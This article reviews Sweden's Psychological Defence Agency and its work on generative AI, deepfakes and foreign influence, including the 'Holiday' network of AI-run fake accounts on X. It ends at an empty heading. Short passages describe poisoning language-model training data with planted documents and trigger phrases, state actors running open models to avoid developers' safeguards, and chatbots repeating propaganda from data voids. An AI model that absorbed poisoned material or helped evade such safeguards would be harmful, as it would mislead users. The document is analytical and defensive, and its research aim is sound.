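# Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency on generative AI, deepfakes and foreign information influence

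## The agency, its task and its publications on AI

The Psychological Defence Agency (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar, MPF) is the Swedish government agency that identifies, analyses and helps to counter deceptive attempts by foreign powers to influence people in Sweden. It opened in 2022. Its staff watch open sources, warn those concerned, train other public bodies and teach the public how foreign influence works. Generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, audio or video, affects all of this work because it makes it easier to create convincing falsehoods and run large numbers of fake accounts.

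The government set out the Psychological Defence Agency's task in a 2021 ordinance. The agency leads the coordination of psychological defence across the public sector. It must be able to identify and analyse malign information influence and other misleading information directed at Sweden or Swedish interests, and to support efforts to counter them. On its web page *Our mission*, the agency offers support to agencies, municipalities, regions, companies and organisations, and commits to strengthening the population's resilience.

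The fullest official account of how the agency works is in *Nationell strategi för psykologiskt försvar*, the national strategy that the Ministry of Defence (Försvarsdepartementet) issued in July 2026. The agency runs courses and exercises for public bodies and voluntary organisations, and for news media only when they ask. Its analysts collect and study openly available material and regularly brief the government and the authorities concerned. The agency chairs a council that includes the Armed Forces and the Security Service, and it belongs to the Election Authority's network for protecting general elections. It also has a separate appropriation for research.

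### A Cold War idea and its revival

The agency defines psychological defence as society's common capabilities for detecting and resisting malign information influence from antagonistic foreign powers. The idea is much older than the agency. *Sveriges psykologiska försvar* (Hjort, 2024), an address by the agency's director general to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, traces the present use of the term to 1941, when the literary scholar Örjan Lindberger toured Sweden arguing that a country needed a psychological defence as much as an air force. In November 1948, months after the communist takeover in Prague, the supreme commander asked the government to secure the supply of information in the event of war. A public inquiry, which reported in 1953, sought to maintain the will to resist among soldiers and civilians exposed to Soviet propaganda by teaching people to recognise propaganda,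 doubt rumours and tell false messages from genuine ones. In peacetime, Sweden's Cold War psychological defence agencies only planned, trained, held exercises and funded research.

Interest in psychological defence faded after the Cold War. The state moved most of the tasks elsewhere in 2002 and closed the remaining board in 2008. Russia's annexation of Crimea reversed the trend, and in 2015 Sweden resumed planning for total defence, the joint military and civil preparation of the whole society for war. Prime Minister Stefan Löfven announced a new agency in 2018, according to Finabel (2025), a body for cooperation between European armies. The agency opened in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Unlike its predecessors, it works against influence every day in peacetime because, according to Hjort, foreign powers now conduct influence in peacetime too, through the internet,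 smartphones and social media.

### Foreign actors, and no Ministry of Truth

The agency deals with foreign actors and leaves domestic opinion alone. A Swede who posts a falsehood about a Swedish party is taking part in domestic debate. In *Psychological Defence and Information Influence* (Falkheimer and Pamment, 2025), a textbook of thirty chapters that the agency published, James Pamment explains that under current readings of Swedish legislation, problems that arise at home are vulnerabilities, which the agency may try to reduce, while those that come from abroad are threats, which it has some powers to tackle.

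Real cases are harder to classify as foreign or domestic. Hjort describes a campaign against Swedish social services, which peaked in 2022 and 2023 and was based on the false story that social services systematically seize Muslim children without legal grounds. The story had circulated since at least 2010 before it went viral in the Middle East, and Russia later exploited anger over Koran burnings to portray Sweden as hostile to Islam. Försvarsdepartementet writes that external and internal threats are now too closely interwoven to assess separately. An agency with a foreign mandate also needs good reason to believe that a foreign power is involved before a case falls within its remit, and anonymous accounts, encryption and anonymisation services hide that involvement.

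The agency also has no power to rule on what is true. Olof Petersson, a political scientist formerly at Uppsala University, gives the democratic argument for this in the textbook's opening chapter. Democracy settles conflicts through debate and voting, so it needs a public sphere in which people can dissent. Attackers exploit this openness by spreading false or irrelevant messages to steer what a country debates and make it harder for citizens to understand their choices. A democracy would damage itself if it responded with censorship and repression, as dictatorships can, so Petersson argues that it must defend itself only by democratic means.

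Petersson adds that a private person may do whatever the law does not forbid, but a government agency may act only where it has a legal foundation, and it must respect equality before the law, objectivity and impartiality. No agency may therefore control the public sphere. "A Ministry of Truth has no place in a democracy," Petersson writes. An agency can still gather intelligence and warn the targets of foreign operations, support research, coordinate others and help the population become more resilient.

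This argument is stronger against censorship than against correction, since an authority that exposes a fabricated story is also making a judgement about facts. Anna Andersson, Sally Longworth and Pontus Winther, the legal researchers who wrote Falkheimer and Pamment's chapter on Swedish law, explain how the law treats the two differently. Authorities may not examine newspapers, books or broadcasts in advance, may not threaten such media with reprisals over suspected falsehoods, and should not comment on editors' decisions. They may correct published errors about their own field if they do so factually, impartially and proportionately. The social services can therefore rebut a lie about themselves, with the agency's help, without anyone deciding what is true for the whole country. Even false statements can be protected under the European Convention on Human Rights.

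The balance is hard to hold for a historical reason. In *A Genealogy of Swedish Psychological Defence*, Ördén (2025) compares official reports from three years and finds a different view of information influence in each: a problem of war in 1953, both a problem of and a response to uncertainty in 1983, and an everyday threat in 2020. Ördén argues that today's difficulties stem from the everyday view. Unlike a war, an everyday threat has no declared enemy or end, and it spreads through the same channels as ordinary political talk, so a liberal state ends up monitoring a debate that it has promised to leave free.

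Ördén's alternative goes back to the Cold War distinction between war and peace, which helped keep attention on domestic vulnerabilities and the politics of resilience. This approach fits poorly with the agency's mandate, which depends heavily on whether influence comes from abroad. The argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, because a domestic fraudster can use the same cheap tools as a foreign intelligence service, and the public needs much the same habits to guard against both.

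### What the agency means by malign influence, and where AI comes in

The Psychological Defence Agency translates *otillbörlig informationspåverkan* as "malign information influence". On its mission page, the agency describes this as information that antagonistic foreign powers deliberately spread to influence a population's beliefs, behaviour and decisions. In its glossary, it requires the information to be misleading, intentional and disruptive. Hjort treats the European Union's term, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), as an equivalent.

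Official definitions of undue influence differ slightly. *Psychological defence*, a plain-language guide on Krisinformation.se, the Swedish authorities' emergency information site, defines it as "not being clear about who you are and what you really want". A fake account run from abroad that repeats accurate news or ordinary opinions meets this definition because its operator hides who is speaking. Under the glossary's wording, the account qualifies only if a false sender makes true information misleading. AI makes such accounts more common because one operator can now supply many of them with plausible, harmless-looking text.

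The agency sets out its basic view of the technology in the Psychological Defence Agency's *AI and malign information influence*, a thematic page for the general public. There it defines generative AI as a form of AI that can rapidly produce new text, images, audio or video, and deepfake as a technique for manipulating images, video or audio to show something that never happened. In everyday use the word also covers the resulting picture or recording. The agency gives five examples of how foreign powers can use AI:

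- False statements by leaders: audio or video in which a politician appears to say something controversial, made to damage trust in that person or stir up unease before an election.
- Fake news sites: entire platforms that look like established media, with articles aimed at specific groups to amplify existing conflicts.
- Manipulated images, video and audio: deepfakes of events such as demonstrations or violent crimes.
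- Automated social media campaigns: networks of fake accounts that mass-produce posts, comments and interactions, so that an opinion or movement seems to have support.
- Misleading crisis information: false warnings, weather reports or advice during a disaster, meant to mislead people or cause panic.

A faked speech or flood warning works only if people believe that particular item. Automated campaigns, and to a large extent fake news sites, rely on quantity, so mediocre text is often good enough. The agency gives no case, date or count for any of the five examples on its list, so the list describes what is possible but is not evidence of how often it happens. Hjort was more guarded in October 2024, saying that people were already using AI-generated material for influence in many ways but that the agency had not yet seen many advanced deepfakes that were truly believable. That observation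 is two years old, and Hjort added that the technology was advancing rapidly.

On the thematic page, the agency also warns that once people know what AI can do, they may suspect genuine material of being AI-generated, which damages their trust in media and organisations. A politician caught on a real recording can then claim it is fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

In response, the agency recommends source criticism, the Swedish practice of checking who is behind a piece of information, and why, before trusting or sharing it. The advice goes back to the 1953 inquiry. It suits an agency that may not judge truth on the public's behalf, since it leaves the judging, and much of the work, to citizens. The agency concedes that manipulated material is becoming harder to detect, so asking about the sender is more useful than looking for odd fingers or blurred edges. How well this protects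 people is less certain. In their introduction, Falkheimer and Pamment point to gaps in Nordic research on the psychological effects of disinformation and on how to develop critical thinking among children and young people.

### Assessments and commissioned research

Outside researchers wrote much of what circulates as the agency's view of AI. In its own name, the agency has published the undated thematic page and an August 2026 report on "Holiday", a partly AI-driven network of fake accounts. It has also published a threat assessment and advice to voters for the elections of 13 September 2026. *The 2026 Election* is the public entry point to both. Hjort's address of 22 October 2024 is close to an agency text, though it appeared under Hjort's own name in the academy's yearbook.

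Outside researchers, including some from the research institute RISE, wrote the studies of language models, deepfakes and financial rumours that the agency commissioned or funded. Outside researchers also wrote the textbook, which includes a chapter on AI and disinformation by Carl Heath. Falkheimer and Pamment's book is dated 2025, but the agency released it in January 2026. Hjort states in the foreword that the authors are responsible for the content. The agency kept a similar distance from *Psychological Defence: Concepts and principles for the 2020s*, which it released in October 2024 (Psychological Defence Agency, 2024). It called the publication's scheme of four principles (resilience, threat intelligence, deterrence and strategic communication) a "promising theoretical contribution" and "perhaps" the foundation for a practical framework, but did not adopt it as policy.

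This distinction affects how much weight to give a claim. When the agency assesses a threat in its own name, it has legal duties of objectivity and factual accuracy. A commissioned researcher can speculate about future technology or recommend new laws without committing the Swedish state to anything. But the commissioned work is not fully independent confirmation of the agency's view. The textbook's editors thank the agency for "support and guidance", and Niklas Rossbach, who wrote the chapter on history, served as an expert on the inquiry that led to the agency's creation.

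### The national strategy of July 2026

The government announced its first national strategy for psychological defence on 28 July 2026, in the Government Offices press release *Nationell strategi ska stärka Sveriges psykologiska försvar* (Regeringskansliet, 2026). The strategy has four pillars: work against malign information influence, the will to defend the country, the preparedness of the media and of channels to the public, and international cooperation. AI appears mainly under the first pillar, as both a threat and a tool.

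Försvarsdepartementet draws on the government's total defence bill for 2025–2030 to describe the threat. AI lets hostile actors generate, process and spread large quantities of information, which makes it harder to tell misleading content from accurate content. They can target messages precisely, reach very many people by mass-producing content, and establish a narrative by repeating it over time. Publicly available services do this efficiently and cheaply, and their quality is steadily improving. The ministry concludes that the whole population needs to know about the rapid development of generative AI. It treats the regulation of platforms and AI services as largely an EU matter. The reasoning is plausible, but the ministry offers no Swedish case of AI-driven influence to support it.

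The ministry wants the agency and its partners to improve their data-driven analysis. By 2030 the agency should be continuously developing AI-based and other tools for collecting and analysing material from open sources, with the intelligence services adding context. The government also instructed the agency to deepen its cooperation with the Armed Forces, the Security Service and the Civil Defence and Resilience Agency, with particular attention to the growing use of AI in the information environment. Under a separate instruction, the agency is to work with the National Cyber Security Centre on links between cyberattacks and information influence.

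The analytical goal has a target year but no measure of success, such as how quickly the agency should detect a network or how many false alarms it can accept. False alarms matter because software that searches open platforms for foreign-run accounts also has to read many Swedish ones, and the ministry's strategy has no rules for handling what the software finds in them.

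## The commissioned studies of language models, deepfakes and financial rumours

In March 2024 Bjurling, Thore and Riad of the research institute RISE wrote a report on large language models, the kind of generative AI that produces text and powers chatbots. *Foreign Information Manipulation & Interference* aims to explain to readers without technical training how weaknesses in these models can help someone create malicious content for FIMI.

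Such weaknesses mattered a great deal in early 2024, when most of the best models ran on the servers of a few companies that could refuse a request or close an account. Fredheim and Pamment (2025), in *Assessing the risks and opportunities posed by AI-enhanced influence operations*, explain that an adversary can now run an open model on its own computers and avoid the checks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build into their models. Almqvist (2026), in *Informationspåverkan, ekonomisk desinformation och Sveriges finansiella stabilitet*, gives the example of Copycop, a Russian operation that set up at least 200 fake websites, some posing as fact-checkers. Its operators probably produced the text with Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The companies' safeguards still matter, but they can no longer keep a well-resourced state from getting a usable model.

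### Heath's chapter on AI and disinformation

Carl Heath's chapter "AI and disinformation" is much broader in scope. It appears in the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Understanding Malign Information Influence*, the second part of Falkheimer and Pamment's textbook. Heath is a senior researcher at RISE and has served as the government's special counsel on protecting democratic dialogue.

Heath starts with text. Language models write fluently on request, and readers often cannot tell their output from human writing. Machine translation can then put the same message into many languages. Heath regards better translation as mostly good, but it also helps outsiders pass as locals. Clumsy Swedish used to give foreign propagandists away, and they can now avoid it at almost no cost.

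Heath describes AI personas as characters, on services such as character.ai and Convai, that talk with users through text, sound, pictures and video. A character can mislead people by design or because the model makes mistakes, and users may not examine what it tells them. Fake social media accounts are a simpler kind of persona. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency (2026) identified a partly AI-driven network on X, "Holiday", with roughly 1,200 such accounts.

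With personal targeting, software searches social media data for people's preferences, beliefs and vulnerabilities, and a model then writes messages to suit each person or group. Richard Wahlund, a professor at the Stockholm School of Economics whom Almqvist interviewed, describes a variant with no target group, in which the operator looks for the message that makes the most people act as intended.

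Evidence on persuasion has grown since Heath wrote. Almqvist reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 language models, and some changed their opinions in under ten minutes. The experimenters found, however, that tailoring arguments to the individual added little persuasive effect compared with how developers had trained and instructed the models. The experiments therefore support Heath's worry about persuasive text more than the worry about personal targeting. Participants had also agreed to a conversation, so the findings may not apply to people scrolling past a stranger's post.

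Heath explains deepfakes through generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks compete. One makes images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones, and training continues until the second often fails. Most image and video generators since about 2022 use diffusion instead. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures step by step, and can then turn pure noise into an image that fits a written description. Detection software that looks for traces of one technique can miss those of the other.

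The chapter's sources are old for such a fast-moving subject. Of the 36 works on the reference list, 27 date from 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. This weakens findings about detection tools, which go out of date quickly, more than findings about readers. If readers in 2020 struggled to recognise machine-written text, they are unlikely to do better against today's models. Heath also names no foreign operation that used any of the methods the chapter describes.

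Heath writes that about 96% of deepfake videos are non-consensual and involve women, citing a 2023 article by Laffier and Rehman. The figure almost certainly comes from a 2019 count by the company Deeptrace, which classed 96% of the deepfake videos it had found online as non-consensual pornography. That count is seven years old and covers only the videos one company could find. Voytiv and Svahn (2026), in *AI-genererat innehåll och desinformation på sociala medier*, a research review for the Swedish media authority, Mediemyndigheten, consider the pornographic share of AI-generated content hard to estimate from open data. Heath's wider point, that this abuse falls mainly on women, does not depend on the exact figure.

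### Data poisoning and data voids

Data poisoning means planting material in the text a model learns from. Developers collect much of that text from the internet and cannot check all of it, so an attacker can publish documents meant to make future models more likely to repeat a chosen account of events. Heath does not say how much material this takes, but Almqvist cites research suggesting that a few hundred false documents can be enough, even for very large models. In one of the two studies behind that claim, though, the planted documents only taught models to produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. Changing what a model writes about a Swedish bank may well be harder.

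Propaganda can also reach a chatbot's answers without entering the training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and if the search finds little except a propaganda site, the chatbot is likely to repeat the site's claims. The risk is greatest in a data void, a topic on which little reliable information exists. Heath gives the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when misinformation surged in the absence of credible sources. He suggests using AI to analyse online conversations and find such gaps, so that authorities have a chance to fill them first.

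*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a Nordic case. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. The Danish military had no such instructor. Almost nothing else online connected the name with fighter jets, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Chatbots did much better where reporting was plentiful. All the leading chatbots except China's DeepSeek identified the massacre in Bucha as a Russian atrocity.

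Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. In March 2025 its analysts tested ten leading chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Moscow-based sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. Separate tests by *The Times* and a Nordic research observatory found that chatbots were especially likely to cite the network in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Finnish and Gaelic, which have fewer reliable sources. By May some chatbots had stopped citing the network's sites but still repeated the same stories from other Russian sources.

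NewsGuard sells a product to counter this problem, so its findings should be read with some caution. Its analysts also begin with known falsehoods, so the one-third rate measures how chatbots handle difficult questions and is weak evidence of how much propaganda ordinary users encounter. The models have also changed since 2025. The language finding still matters for Sweden, because a small language has more gaps in reliable material that propaganda can fill.

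### The liar's dividend

Heath shares the agency's concern that politicians will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, and expects such denials to add to a wider distrust of the media.

The main evidence, which Heath cites, comes from five experiments that Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal involving one of four politicians or, in two of the studies, watched it on video. Some then read a reply in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed that people can no longer know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. For comparison, others read an apology or a plain denial, or saw no reply.

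When scandals were reported in text, the lie won politicians more support than silence or an apology and at least as much as a plain denial, with gains across the political spectrum. It mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents helped in one study. The dividend was therefore weakest in the situation that most worries people about deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues also generally found no fall in trust in the media, which counts against Heath's argument that individual denials lead to general distrust, although a single survey experiment cannot rule out a slow decline over years. In another experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the politicians' gains.

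*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), a newer study, did find a liar's dividend for video. In a German sample of 182 people, most of them students, participants watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The false claim also made participants more likely to think the clip had been manipulated. Trust in the media again did not change significantly.

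The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of lying because it compared lying with apologising, and a politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed the accusation. It had no group that read nothing. The study's own analysis supports this interpretation, as the belief that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Familiarity may explain some of the contrast with the American experiments, where participants already knew half of the videos to some degree. Falsely calling a clip a deepfake may therefore work best when the politician is little known and nobody has yet checked the clip. Both sets of experiments predate the much better video generators of 2026, so the reassuring American result for video may no longer hold.

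### Heath's remedies

Heath doubts that technology can solve the problem. Platforms earn money from attention, and misleading material often attracts it, so removing individual posts leaves the incentive in place. Heath therefore wants platforms to give users control over the recommendations they see. Heath also wants regulation to address disinformation while protecting freedom of expression, and developers to build in safeguards against deceptive use. These aims are reasonable but general. Heath proposes no specific legal duty and cites no evidence that user control reduces the spread of disinformation.

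AI-assisted fact-checking software can retrieve documents, extract evidence, assess whether a source supports or contradicts a claim, and suggest a verdict. In a 2018 experiment that Heath cites, people judged claims more accurately when they saw correct predictions from a model, but wrong predictions misled them. Heath's conclusion that people and software should share the work seems sensible, especially since fact-checking also reduced the liar's dividend. However, human checkers cannot keep up with text that costs almost nothing to produce.

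Heath also emphasizes media literacy. The 2021 study cited to support this found that raising awareness did not make people better at spotting deepfakes. This is a serious problem for lessons in looking for visual flaws, but less so for lessons in source criticism, which are also one of the few remedies on Heath's list that the agency can provide itself.

### Whether the fears are overblown

Before the 2024 elections, politicians, researchers and news media warned of a wave of AI-generated misinformation. According to Sadeghi, several analysts later judged those fears largely overblown. Foreign actors used generative AI, but falsehoods still came from simple video edits, memes and altered headlines. Sadeghi largely agrees, and regards what chatbots absorb and repeat as the greater threat.

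Later observations partly support the sceptics. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, published in March 2026 by Hybrid CoE, a European centre for countering hybrid threats, describes Russia as having limited AI of its own and using widely available tools to strengthen tactics it already had. China has advanced domestic AI, which state-linked actors can use to tailor content, monitor on a large scale and target foreign audiences. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Information influence targeting European elections in 2025* lists deepfakes, along with forged documents and voice recordings, as common kinds of fake "leak" before one parliamentary election. The agency found attempts to interfere in Norway's election but did not consider that they had any impact.

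AI can still do harm when an election result is unchanged, since cheaper production lets an operator try more often and in more languages. But an unchanged result is a good reason to ask for evidence of effects as well as capabilities. Much of the available research cannot provide evidence of effects for Sweden. Voytiv and Svahn of the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) searched for studies of AI-generated content on social media from June 2022 to June 2025. They kept 70 academic articles from 2,316 hits and added 14 reports from institutes and public bodies.

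Most authors worked at American or British universities. Three studies came from Finland and one from Sweden. Twitter/X supplied data for 24 articles and TikTok for 11. Researchers seldom examined Snapchat systematically, although it is among the platforms Swedes use most on a daily basis. Voytiv and Svahn suggest that convenience may explain the imbalance, since Twitter gave researchers free access to its data until February 2023. The few large studies often used synthetic or proprietary data instead of real interactions.

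The review has limits, including its almost complete reliance on publications in English, but it documents how studies were found and selected, which Heath's chapter does not. It also shows that there is little evidence from Nordic social media to support either Heath's warnings or the claim that such warnings are overblown. Almqvist cites a 2025 survey by the agency in which three in four of 1,050 Swedish adults worried about AI's role in false information from foreign powers.

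### Financial rumours and fake video

The Psychological Defence Agency and the civil contingencies agency, MSB, also commissioned *Desinformation på olika arenor* (Hedin Ekström, 2025), which covers disinformation in settings from the Arctic to Gothenburg. The Psychological Defence Agency also funded the report on financial stability by Gustav Almqvist, a researcher at the Stockholm School of Economics, though the authors alone are responsible for its conclusions.

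Almqvist's team searched Swedish and international news archives, reviewed research and interviewed seven experts in Sweden, Britain, France and the United States. They identified nine risks and grouped them by who is harmed first. Harm can then spread from individuals to wider systems, for example when enough defrauded savers lose confidence in the financial system.

| Level | Who or what suffers first | Risks |
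|---|---|---|
| Micro | Individuals | Investment fraud, manipulated language models, counterfeit money |
| Meso | Organisations | Insiders working for others, rumours, violence for hire |
| Macro | Public opinion and trust in institutions | Propaganda, conspiracy theories, front organisations |

The method suits a survey of possible threats but cannot show how likely each one is. Almqvist acknowledges this, calling the work a judgement under uncertainty.

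Fake video appears mainly as a tool of fraud. Swindlers used fake videos of Erik Thedéen, governor of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, to promote a cryptocurrency scam, and the bank had to warn the public. In Hong Kong, an employee transferred more than a quarter of a billion kronor on orders given in a video meeting where the finance director and all the other colleagues were deepfakes. Almqvist also cites a finding by Signicat, a company that sells digital identity checks, that deepfakes are the third most common kind of identity fraud in the financial sector.

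These cases are better evidence than anything in Heath's chapter that fake video can deceive people at great cost, but they are weak evidence of foreign influence because the people behind them wanted money. Almqvist concedes that open sources seldom show a foreign power starting or spreading investment fraud to influence a population. The argument for concern is that states and criminals share tools and sometimes interests. North Korea's Lazarus group steals cryptocurrency for the regime, and a state could lend its influence networks to fraudsters or pay them to cause disruption. Todd Helmus of the American research organisation RAND, one of the seven experts, did not think hostile actors had turned to financial markets yet.

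Rumours about banks predate generative AI and do not depend on it. A false rumour that a Swedish bank faced bankruptcy once spread in Latvia by text message and on a Russian-language counterpart to Twitter. According to media reports, customers withdrew 130 million kronor. Social media has since made such events faster. When Silicon Valley Bank got into difficulty in the United States, customers tried to withdraw nearly half a trillion kronor in one day, although that bank's problems were real.

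Almqvist doubts that a wholly false rumour could bring down a Swedish bank, because the bank and the authorities can deny it quickly and the state guarantees most savers' deposits. A partly true rumour is more dangerous, and the greatest risk may be a foreign power that knows something damaging and accurate, which a deepfake detector would not help against. A British experiment suggested that AI-generated articles about failing banks can make people more inclined to withdraw their money, but it measured intentions rather than actual withdrawals. It also came from Say No to Disinfo, whose chief executive, Sahil Shah, is another of Almqvist's interviewees.

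In the Stockholm School of Economics' *Threats to the economy can start with a rumor*, Almqvist expects AI to increase the number of attacks because fraudsters and hackers can work faster and at lower cost. In the full report, however, Almqvist worries more about a patient adversary that combines several methods when Sweden is already vulnerable, for instance during a banking crisis or a change of currency. Almqvist thinks this could damage the country's financial stability more than any of the nine risks would in its present form under normal conditions. This is an informed scenario, as the team documented no such campaign. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial supervisor, takes a compatible view in *Financial stability and preparedness* (2026), that the financial system is stable but AI could make its risks more complex and harder to assess.

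Almqvist proposes public education, staff training, safer company procedures and more research. Shah points to a more specific weakness. Banks have clear responsibilities for cyberattacks, but they often have no system that connects posts about a bank with its customers' withdrawals.

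## The "Holiday" network of AI-driven accounts

The commissioned studies contain few Swedish cases of foreign influence that relied on AI. On 31 August 2026, two weeks before the election, the Psychological Defence Agency published a report on one such case, the Holiday network on X. The agency believes a state bought this bot network, a set of fake accounts under common control, from a company in East Asia and used it against Sweden and several other countries in 2025 and 2026.

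Holiday is an example of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts act together under false identities. Deception about who is speaking defines this behaviour, and the content may be true, false or opinion. The agency therefore does not need to take a view on a government proposal to expose a fake account that praises it.

### The trade in fake accounts

Holiday came from a market known as disinformation as a service, in which private suppliers sell influence campaigns, fake accounts or engagement. The agency divides a simplified history of this market into three periods. From about 2010 to 2018, foreign powers came to use online disinformation regularly, through invented personas, coordinated posts, bots and targeted advertising. Much of the work took place in troll farms, where people posted by hand under false names. States that had wanted full control over their campaigns began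 to outsource much of the work to private firms with ties to the state.

From about 2019 to 2024, more private companies offered influence operations for sale, and authoritarian states were no longer the main users. Political consultants sold covert manipulation, influencers took money to spread coordinated political messages, and suppliers ran fake influencer networks and hashtag campaigns, making it harder to tell marketing from hidden propaganda.

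Since then, generative AI has made campaigns cheaper and easier to expand. The agency says that AI-driven networks have largely replaced the troll farms and that one computer can now run a whole campaign. The software can operate thousands of accounts, write in several languages in real time and add local references to help the accounts blend in. A New York Times investigation, which The Jerusalem Post summarised in September 2026, also found that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots.

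AI has replaced much of the writing, but Holiday's supplier still depends on a stock of old accounts, because AI cannot give an account ten years of history. The supplier also still charges more when a job needs manual work by people with local knowledge.

A state gains reach and deniability by hiring a contractor. It can also launder information, so that a message appears to come from someone else. For example, it might pay an influencer to share a claim and then have a bot network amplify it. Few of the ordinary users who then pass the claim on can tell where it started.

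The agency surveyed several services that sell social media engagement and compiled approximate price ranges for autumn 2026. It describes buying engagement as fairly easy and cheap. Customers can order likes, followers, views, shares and comments, as well as verified or old accounts. Buyers include influencers and companies that want more attention, fraudsters, and foreign powers.

NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, tested this market independently and published its results in January 2026. In a trial with sponsored content on five platforms, it spent €252 and got 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 inauthentic comments. Even if the whole sum went on comments, each cost less than 1.5 cents. The trial supports the agency's view that engagement is cheap, but it is a poor guide to what Holiday cost because old accounts that converse in good Swedish cost more than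 bulk comments.

### How Holiday operated

The Riksbank found the first accounts after taking part in an agency-led exercise to improve the bank's ability to detect and handle malign information influence. The agency later established that the accounts belonged to a larger network, which grew and became more sophisticated.

The accounts in the Swedish part of the network were all more than ten years old. In spring 2025 their operators changed the usernames, erased traces of earlier activity and falsified location data so that every account appeared to connect from Sweden. The accounts then had a long history with no embarrassing content, and a user who checked only a profile's age and location would have found nothing wrong. But the profiles had similar creation dates, few followers and generic AI-generated pictures.

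During spring 2025, when the government or an opposition party made a proposal, some accounts praised it and others attacked it. Each account kept a consistent character, for or against the government, with an interest in a subject such as immigration, the economy or the climate. The accounts also posted about football matches in Allsvenskan, the top Swedish league, and about longing for the summer holidays. The agency thinks this was probably meant to make them seem more human.

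Supporting both sides makes sense if the aim is to make the debate angrier rather than to help one party win. It also helps hide the coordination, because people who look for coordinated accounts often expect them to agree. In its public guidance page *AI and election interference*, the Psychological Defence Agency warns that large groups of fake accounts can present different viewpoints, which makes manipulation harder to detect.

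In late 2025 the operators temporarily deactivated the network. The agency offers three possible explanations without choosing between them: a planned break in a longer development process, new instructions from the buyer, or an attempt to avoid detection.

The network returned a few months later with about 1,200 accounts and was active around the clock. Its language was more polished and included sarcasm and humour. The accounts now followed whatever was trending among Swedish users of X and replied directly to real people, including some with large followings. They also joined pile-ons against Swedish politicians and other public figures, public authorities, companies and media organisations.

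Some months earlier, BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026) had described a similar kind of operation in general terms, in which networks of AI personas use local slang, avoid repetitive patterns and stay in online communities for years. Such swarms also constantly run small experiments to find the messages that attract the most engagement, then spread the most successful ones. Holiday in 2026 matched this description in its natural language and its contact with real users. The agency says that AI helps suppliers adjust messages to users' responses, but its account of Holiday describes the network following trends and documents no such experiments. Holiday was therefore a step towards a swarm, and may have been a fairly simple one.

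### How much the accounts posted

Holiday produced more than 50,000 posts, comments and shares, or about 42 for each of its 1,200 accounts. The network was active for roughly a year, excluding the pause, so the average account posted less than once a week.

This average is probably too low for 2026, because the network grew and many accounts may have joined late. But even if the network had produced its entire output within four months, each account would have posted only about once every three days. The agency's description of round-the-clock activity must therefore apply to the network as a whole. A few busy accounts may have produced much of the material. Holiday targeted several countries, so the total is an upper limit on what it aimed at Sweden.

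Low output per account can help the operator avoid detection. *More sophistication, less slop*, an analysis by the American contractor Two Six Technologies of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that operators were making their accounts behave more like humans, partly to avoid the platforms' bot detection. Detection tools often look for repetitive behaviour, mechanical timing and high-volume posting, according to VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*. An account that posts once or twice a week about politics and football shows little of this. The network becomes conspicuous only when someone examines many of its accounts together.

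### Who was behind it

The Psychological Defence Agency sees clear indications that a supplier in East Asia created Holiday, and it says it has evidence that a state ordered the network and was behind it. The agency has made no definitive technical attribution, and it names neither the state nor the supplier.

Investigators can have evidence of a state buyer without a technical attribution. Technical traces, such as server addresses and login patterns, lead to whoever runs the accounts. If that is a contractor, the traces may stop there, and evidence linking it to the buyer has to come from orders, payments, messages or human sources. An agency may have good reasons to keep such evidence secret, but readers then cannot judge how strong it is and have to take the most important claim in the report largely on trust.

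The supplier's location is weak evidence of who the buyer was, because the company advertises to customers worldwide and takes orders through channels on the messaging service Telegram. It sells ready-made sets of hundreds or thousands of accounts and offers to run them. It also sells hacking, smear campaigns and doxxing, the publication of private information to frighten or threaten someone. Accounts from Holiday had earlier appeared in campaigns aimed at audiences in the United States, China and Taiwan, with other names, pictures and languages. The agency thinks the same supplier probably created those campaigns and sold them to other customers. The accounts' history is therefore also weak evidence of who wanted to influence Sweden.

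Some of the behaviour could also have a commercial explanation. A supplier that wants to sell convincing Swedish accounts has reason to give them opinions, let them discuss football and practise on trending topics. It might even argue both sides to show what the product can do. The published behaviour alone does not rule this out, but the agency's undisclosed evidence of a state order may do so.

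French authorities were more open about a similar case. *How disinformation attacks targeted the Scottish election* (Paterson, 2026) reports that they revealed hundreds of inauthentic accounts had posted more than 1,000 comments between January and May 2026, mainly about John Swinney, the Scottish National Party and the Scottish Government. They named an Israeli firm, BlackCore, as the organiser. Naming a company allows it to respond to the accusation and helps platforms and journalists look for its other work. It does not by itself identify the customer, though, so the agency would still have had to decide how much to disclose about the state.

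The French disclosure came five weeks after Scotland voted. The Swedish agency published its findings before the election, when voters and organisations could still use them. That is a good reason to publish an incomplete account.

### How X came to close the accounts

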